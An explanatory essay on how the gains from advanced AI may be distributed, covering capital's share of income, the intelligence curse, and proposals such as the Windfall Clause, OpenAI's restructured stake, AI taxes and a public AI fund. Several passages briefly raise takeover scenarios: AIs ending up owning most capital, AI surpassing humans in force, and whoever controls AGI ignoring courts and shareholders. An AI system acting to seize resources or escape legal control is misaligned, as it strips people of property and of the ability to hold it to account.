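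The claim that controlling AI means deciding who benefits is therefore partly right about a monopolist. But a monopolist's choice between low prices and stable employment would affect millions of people who had no say in it, which is a reason not to treat it as an ordinary pricing decision.

### What people have gained so far

AI use at work is common but often light. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

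Profits have been slower to respond. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. Employees may be using the time they save to do better work or to finish early, or their companies may be passing the savings on to customers. Many of the savings may also be small. The survey can't show which of these explanations are correct.

The owners of AI companies have done much better. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026. At the later valuation, a founder's 1% stake would have been worth $3.8 billion, and an employee's 0.01% stake $38 million. All of that growth came before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, so most small investors couldn't share in it directly.

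These fortunes depend on what investors expect AI companies to earn, and those expectations may be wrong. But a founder who sells shares at a high price keeps the money even if the company never earns the expected profits. The founder then gains at the expense of later investors, and Nordhaus's method wouldn't count that gain as a profit from innovation.

### If machines replace workers

Everything so far assumes that most people can still earn a living. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, considers what would happen if they couldn't. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

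Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As people accumulated machines, each extra machine earned less because there were only so many workers to use it, and those workers became more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%. But if robots can operate the machines, owners can keep adding both, and workers lose their advantage.

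Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative cost of the two changes by 1%. More machines per worker raise capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lower it if the elasticity is below 1.

Suppose capital starts with 30% of income and the number of machines per worker rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 4%. If it is 2, capital's share rises to 58%, and a hundredfold increase in machines would take it to 81%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found that machines have not been good substitutes for labour in the United States, but they expect advanced AI and robotics to change that.

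Who gains would then depend on who owns capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Many others have most of their wealth in an ordinary house, which automation is unlikely to make much more valuable. Private companies, which small investors usually can't buy into, have also grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

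Poor countries might suffer most. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, largely by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, that way of catching up would disappear.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise substantially but doubts that it would reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines would have to substitute perfectly for people in every task, or capital would have to grow forever without its returns falling too low to reward saving. A shortage of land or energy could prevent such growth.

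Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete. If savers want a 5% return and a $100,000 robot loses 10% of its value in a year, the robot has to earn $15,000 that year to be worth buying. If better robots make it lose half its value, it has to earn $55,000. So the progress that lets machines replace workers also makes it harder for the machines' owners to profit.

Albrecht is right that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%, but the claim that controlling AI decides who benefits doesn't require it to. If workers got only 20% of national income, their political and economic position would be very different from today's. They wouldn't necessarily be poorer, though. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 70% to 14%, total wages would double.

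In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why human owners would keep their property if AI could do everything better than they can. The legal system might let AIs own capital, in which case they would probably end up with most of it. Or whoever had the strongest AI might ignore other people's claims. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

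This objection matters for the claim about who benefits, because Trammell and Patel's argument is about ownership rather than control. A pensioner with shares in an AI company gets some of its profits but has no influence over its models. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's board but have no financial stake in it. As long as courts enforce property rights, the people who control AI may not be the ones who collect the income from it. If courts could no longer enforce those rights, shares would be worth little and control of the AI would be worth a great deal.

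Mowshowitz is also less worried than Trammell and Patel about inequality itself. He thinks that if AI made the world extremely rich, a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable. But he accepts that people have reason to fear great wealth because it turns into power. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that AI will do more damage because it has arrived when wealth and political influence are already very unequal, unlike in the America of the 1950s and 1960s.

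### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument from income to politics. Governments educate people and build roads partly because a productive population pays more tax. Companies train their staff and pay them well for similar reasons. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did nearly all the work, powerful people could get their income from AI and would lose much of their reason to invest in anyone else. Ordinary people could also no longer bargain by withholding their work.

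The name comes from the "resource curse". Some governments get so much money from oil that they hardly need to tax their citizens, and many of these governments are corrupt or repressive. Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government has used the oil money for the public. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and they want stronger democratic institutions.

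There is evidence that oil can harm democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low, spend more on winning support, and pay for stronger security forces.

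But countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, and some were autocracies long before anyone drilled there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to account for this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over long periods. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in some of their tests greater reliance was associated with less authoritarianism.

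Other researchers have defended the original finding. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) studied oil discoveries, whose timing depends partly on luck. Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq had to begin with, left a country's democracy score, 30 years later, almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that oil began to hold back transitions to democracy only after the 1970s. Foreign companies had earlier taken much of the profit, but governments in many oil-producing countries then took control of the industry and received far more of the money.

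If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes mostly from a government having a large income of its own. American AI companies are private, so the resource curse would be a bigger risk if the state took them over, or if taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages. Even a tax meant to share the gains could make a government less dependent on its citizens. Countries without large AI companies could instead lose their income from taxing wages and get little to replace it.

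Oil states also show that people can lack political influence without living in poverty. Qatar and Kuwait charge their citizens no personal income tax and give them generous public services. But migrants, who make up most of the population in both countries, get much less. In a world living off AI, a government might likewise treat a favoured group well without giving it any power, and most people might not belong to that group. This is probably the clearest picture of what it would mean for whoever controls AI to decide who benefits.

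AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because advanced AI might also replace the doctors, soldiers and engineers that oil states still need. But most repressive oil states never had well-established democracies. Voters in a well-established democracy could see the change coming and act while their votes still counted.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if nobody needed human labour. They expect redistribution to become easier in some ways, because governments would no longer worry about discouraging hard work. They call it hopeless to try to keep human labour essential for ever, and compare this to avoiding labour-saving machines to stay fit instead of going to the gym. They suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because they could still cause destruction. This is not a very reassuring basis for democracy. Mowshowitz agrees with the researcher Jan Kulveit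 that people would lose that power too once AI was far better at using force.

### When the claim holds

Whoever controls advanced AI will come close to deciding who benefits if four things are true:

1. Nobody else can offer a close substitute or copy the AI quickly.
2. No supplier, such as a chip-maker or cloud company, can take most of the profit.
3. Workers have little bargaining power, so higher output doesn't raise their wages.
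4. No independent government can tax the holder and decide how to spend the money.

These conditions are matters of degree. A company with a six-month lead can decide who gets the newest abilities for six months, but it has little control over who gets the older ones. If an intelligence explosion happened inside a single company, its owners might meet the first three conditions within a few years, leaving the government as the main obstacle. A government that ran the only advanced AI project would face no such obstacle unless its courts and legislature could still restrain it.

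Control is also more useful for withholding benefits than for directing them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 within a day. But it couldn't have used that power to make an American employer share the savings from Fable 5 with its staff, or to give a translator another job.

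## Ways of sharing the gains

If a few companies or governments end up with most of the gains from advanced AI, they could still share them. Proposals range from billionaires' pledges to a public fund that would own half the industry. They differ in who pays, who decides where the money goes, who receives it and who can end the arrangement.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies legally commit now to give away part of any extremely large profits they earn later, meaning profits that no firm could make without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The commitment works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher brackets of profit. The brackets are set as percentages of world output instead of fixed sums, so they rise as the world economy grows.

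| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Portion of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company's profits equal 2% of world output. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits above 1%. The two payments come to 0.009% and 0.2% of world output, for a total of 0.209%, or about 10.5% of the company's profits. If world output were $100 trillion, the company would earn $2 trillion and give away $209 billion a year.

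America's 21% corporate tax would take about twice as much from the same profit. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they see two advantages in the Clause. Its supporters need only persuade individual firms, not a political majority. The money can also cross borders, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home. An equal split of $209 billion would give everyone on Earth about $25, or each of the poorest billion people $209.

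The Clause is cheap to sign while a windfall is unlikely. For a hypothetical firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost should also make signing legal, because American courts judge directors' decisions by how they looked at the time. But a firm that thought its chance was 50% would face at least fifty times the expected cost, so companies have less reason to sign as they get closer to a windfall.

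With world output at $100 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its profits passed $100 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue, before costs, was running at about $50 billion a year in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The jump from 1% to 20% also gives a firm a strong reason to split up. Two companies each earning 1% of world output would owe a total of 0.018%, less than a tenth of what one company earning 2% would owe. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and hope careful drafting can limit them. They leave open who would distribute the money, but they want the distributor to be accountable and the public to see the spending as fair.

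### OpenAI's cap and the stake that replaced it

OpenAI once had a simpler version of the same idea. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited the first investors to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above an investor's limit would go to the non-profit.

That cap ended with the restructuring of October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now hold ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company and has no cap. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%. Microsoft has about 27%, and employees and other investors have the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

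Whether this is a better deal for the public depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the cap would have limited investors and staff to a total of $2 trillion. This number is invented, and the comparison ignores the warrant.

| OpenAI's total value | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
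| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is worth more if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but far less if it comes to dominate the economy, which is what the cap was meant for. The warrant would make up some of the difference, but OpenAI says only that it would bring "significant" extra equity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, doubts that the company will honour it. He also thinks a fair deal would have left the non-profit with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

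Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defends the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the non-profit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage, since under the cap the non-profit might have waited decades and received nothing.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of that sum. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation started the year with only $14 million and got its shares in late October. The Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to meet the US requirement to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would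 be more than $8 billion.

The Foundation can appoint and dismiss all the company's directors, so it has more power than an ordinary shareholder with a 26% stake. But when the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, who runs the company. OpenAI planned to have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board within a year. If the Foundation ever wanted the company to put the public ahead of its profits, largely the same people would be making the decision for both organizations.

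### The Anthropic founders' pledge

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match their donations. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation, a founder with 1% of the company would give away about $3 billion and keep $760 million.

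The founders' pledge is generous, but it covers only their own wealth. If together they owned 10% of Anthropic, the pledge would apply to 8% of the company, and the other shareholders could keep everything they earned. The founders also choose the causes and the timing. A founder who hasn't yet transferred the shares to a charity or a trust can back out, and one who has may still have a lot of influence by deciding how to spend $3 billion.

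### Taxes and payments to everyone

Governments don't have to wait for anyone to share the gains voluntarily. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei suggests they start by helping people who lose work, including through wage insurance, which covers the difference between a worker's old salary and a lower new one. The translator in the earlier example, whose pay fell from $3,000 a month to $2,000, would get $1,000 a month. He also suggests tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs.

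Amodei thinks governments would probably need to support many people's incomes for the long term if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. One option is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He would fund it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, the profit people make from selling assets. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give each person some investments.

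AI companies are still much too small to pay for a basic income by themselves. Giving 340 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. If the government took all of OpenAI's revenue, it could give each American $147 a year. A capital gains tax would also apply to people who got rich from chip-makers or from firms that use AI well. But investors usually pay it only when they sell, so a founder can put it off for decades.

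Members of Congress have proposed narrower taxes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a plan to tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and companies charge for. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly wants to create a fund that uses technology companies' profits to help workers, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

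A tax on tokens and a tax on profits would fall on different people. If competition keeps AI companies' prices close to their costs, they will pass most of a token tax on to users. A profits tax takes most from companies that can charge high prices, but it collects nothing from a company that makes a loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all losing money as of June (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

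Data centres are easier to tax because nobody can hide one or move it abroad. But many communities would rather keep them out, and those that do get no tax from them. Weidinger (2026), in *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*, counts 47 local and state ballot measures on data centres this year, most of them to restrict construction. Voters favoured allowing construction only in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota.

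### Public funds and government shareholdings

A government could also own part of the industry. Alaska has invested some of its oil revenue in a public fund for 50 years and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which cites Alaska's fund as a model.

The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including chips, data centres and advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and each old share would then represent half as much of the company as before. A conglomerate would first have to separate its AI business from the rest.

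Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from the same party, and could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put people on the companies' boards to promote workers' welfare, public safety and fair competition, even if that reduced profits.

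Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments and public services. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, enough for roughly $1,000 per American in the first year. OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, so half of it would contribute only $426 billion, and most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies. The estimate also depends on share prices not falling after the government takes half of every company.

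Getting cash from the shares would be hard. The bill says payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, and many AI companies make no profit and pay no dividends. The commissioners might have to press the profitable ones, such as chip-makers, to pay out more.

President Trump has discussed a voluntary version, in which companies would offer the government smaller stakes. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. Paying out 5% of that stake's value each year would give each American about $6. OpenAI would benefit if owning the stake made the government less willing to let it fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want this kind of protection against regulation and Chinese competition.

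Any public stake gives the government a conflict of interest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would have a financial reason to help the company grow. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* similarly argues that the Sanders bill creates perverse incentives by putting the government in the boardroom. Voters who expected an annual AI dividend might also object if regulators blocked a profitable but dangerous model. The bill tries to deal with this by telling the fund's directors to promote safety, but they would answer to commissioners chosen by politicians.

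Voluntary stakes are legally safer than compulsory ones. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that companies consented to the Trump administration's earlier stakes. For example, the administration bought shares in the chip-maker Intel with money Congress had already set aside for the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. According to that report, from late August, the bill was still a proposal, and nobody had published details of the White House talks as of July.

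### Sharing between countries

The Sanders bill argues that AI gets its economic value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including centuries of books, art and code, and that its wealth must therefore benefit humanity. Seger and colleagues also see profit-sharing partly as compensation for the human work that AI was trained on. Yet the bill would pay only people in the United States, so a Brazilian novelist whose books helped to train a model would get nothing.

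*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates three things that countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as compute; access to finished models; and the money made from AI. Chips can help a country develop its own AI industry but are also useful to its army. A supplier that runs a model can cut off a country's access to it. Money is the most flexible, but a corrupt government can keep it.

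Amodei would use all three to recruit members for his coalition of democracies. He wants to make "the costs of remaining outside it clear", so it matters to his plan that members get things others don't.

By contrast, Forethought proposes an international AGI project that would share benefits with outsiders and promise to respect their sovereignty, so that they would have less reason to attack it. Withholding benefits would make joining more attractive, but it would also make outsiders more afraid of being permanently left behind.

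The two plans could be combined if the coalition divided the benefits by type. It could keep advanced chips and military help for its members while giving everyone medicines, better crops and software repairs. These would do little to help a hostile army, and people wouldn't suffer because their government had refused to join. But sharing them would not do much to reassure a government that feared conquest.

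In a crisis, countries may not keep even a promise to share medicine. COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries with Covid-19 vaccines, relied on the Serum Institute of India for most of its early doses. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government stopped exports, and deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November. India was trying to protect its own people, who were dying. An AI coalition in its own emergency would face the same pressure.

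### The commitment problem

A company or government may sincerely promise to share the gains from AI while it still depends on other people, then become powerful enough to ignore them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The promise may become more expensive to keep just as other people lose the power to enforce it. Under the Windfall Clause, the company in the earlier example would save $209 billion a year by refusing to pay. Today a court could seize its property, but a company with a decisive strategic advantage might not have to obey the court.

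When nineteenth-century European elites feared revolution, they could have promised the poor more generous public spending, then withdrawn it once the unrest passed. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because it gave poorer people the power to insist on redistribution later. The equivalent for AI would be for those who control it to give other people shares, votes or access now, instead of promising them money later.

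OpenAI's cap failed long before anyone had that much power, because the company needed more capital and investors wanted stock with no cap. OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control of the company, but it dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court to protect a charity's assets. The public kept more than it otherwise would have because officials outside OpenAI had the legal power to object.

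The arrangements differ in how well they would hold up:

| Arrangement | While courts can enforce the law | If the holder can ignore the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | A founder can usually withdraw it before giving | Depends on goodwill |
| Windfall Clause | Binding if well drafted, though firms may find loopholes | Depends on goodwill |
| Shares held by a foundation or the public | The owners can sue and use their votes | Worth only what the holder chooses to pay |
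| Taxes and basic income | Binding on companies until the legislature changes the law | The holder can refuse to pay |
| Chips or model weights already handed over | Hard to take back | Still useful, unless the holder seizes them or moves far ahead |

Most of the protection in the middle column comes from institutions that already exist. Shares are stronger than pledges because shareholders don't have to ask for what they already own. Voting shares are stronger still, because managers can avoid paying dividends if shareholders have no vote. Shares also give more people a reason to defend the courts. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is much more secure than its warrant, because the Foundation already owns the shares, while the warrant depends on what the company does over the next 15 years.

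A public fund needs protection from politicians as well as companies. Alaska's constitution stops legislators from spending the principal of the state's fund, but it doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the veto was legal. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the Sanders bill. The bill has the same weakness because it lets Congress decide each year how to spend the money. Universal capital accounts might be safer because each person would own a particular set of investments, and voters would notice if a government tried to take them.

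None of these laws would restrain whoever controlled advanced AI if they no longer needed to obey the law. Forethought warns that if a company ran the first AGI project, its chief executive could start ignoring the shareholders. A government in the same position could ignore its own tax laws, and nobody could make it pay a basic income. Sharing the gains would then depend on what those in control wanted, or on what the AI's developers had trained it to refuse.

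Benefits that people already have would be the hardest to take away. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but terrorists can use it too, and it will be out of date within a year or so. AI-designed medicines carry less risk. If a country has a drug's formula, the legal right to use it and a factory that can make it, its patients can keep taking the drug even if they lose access to AI.
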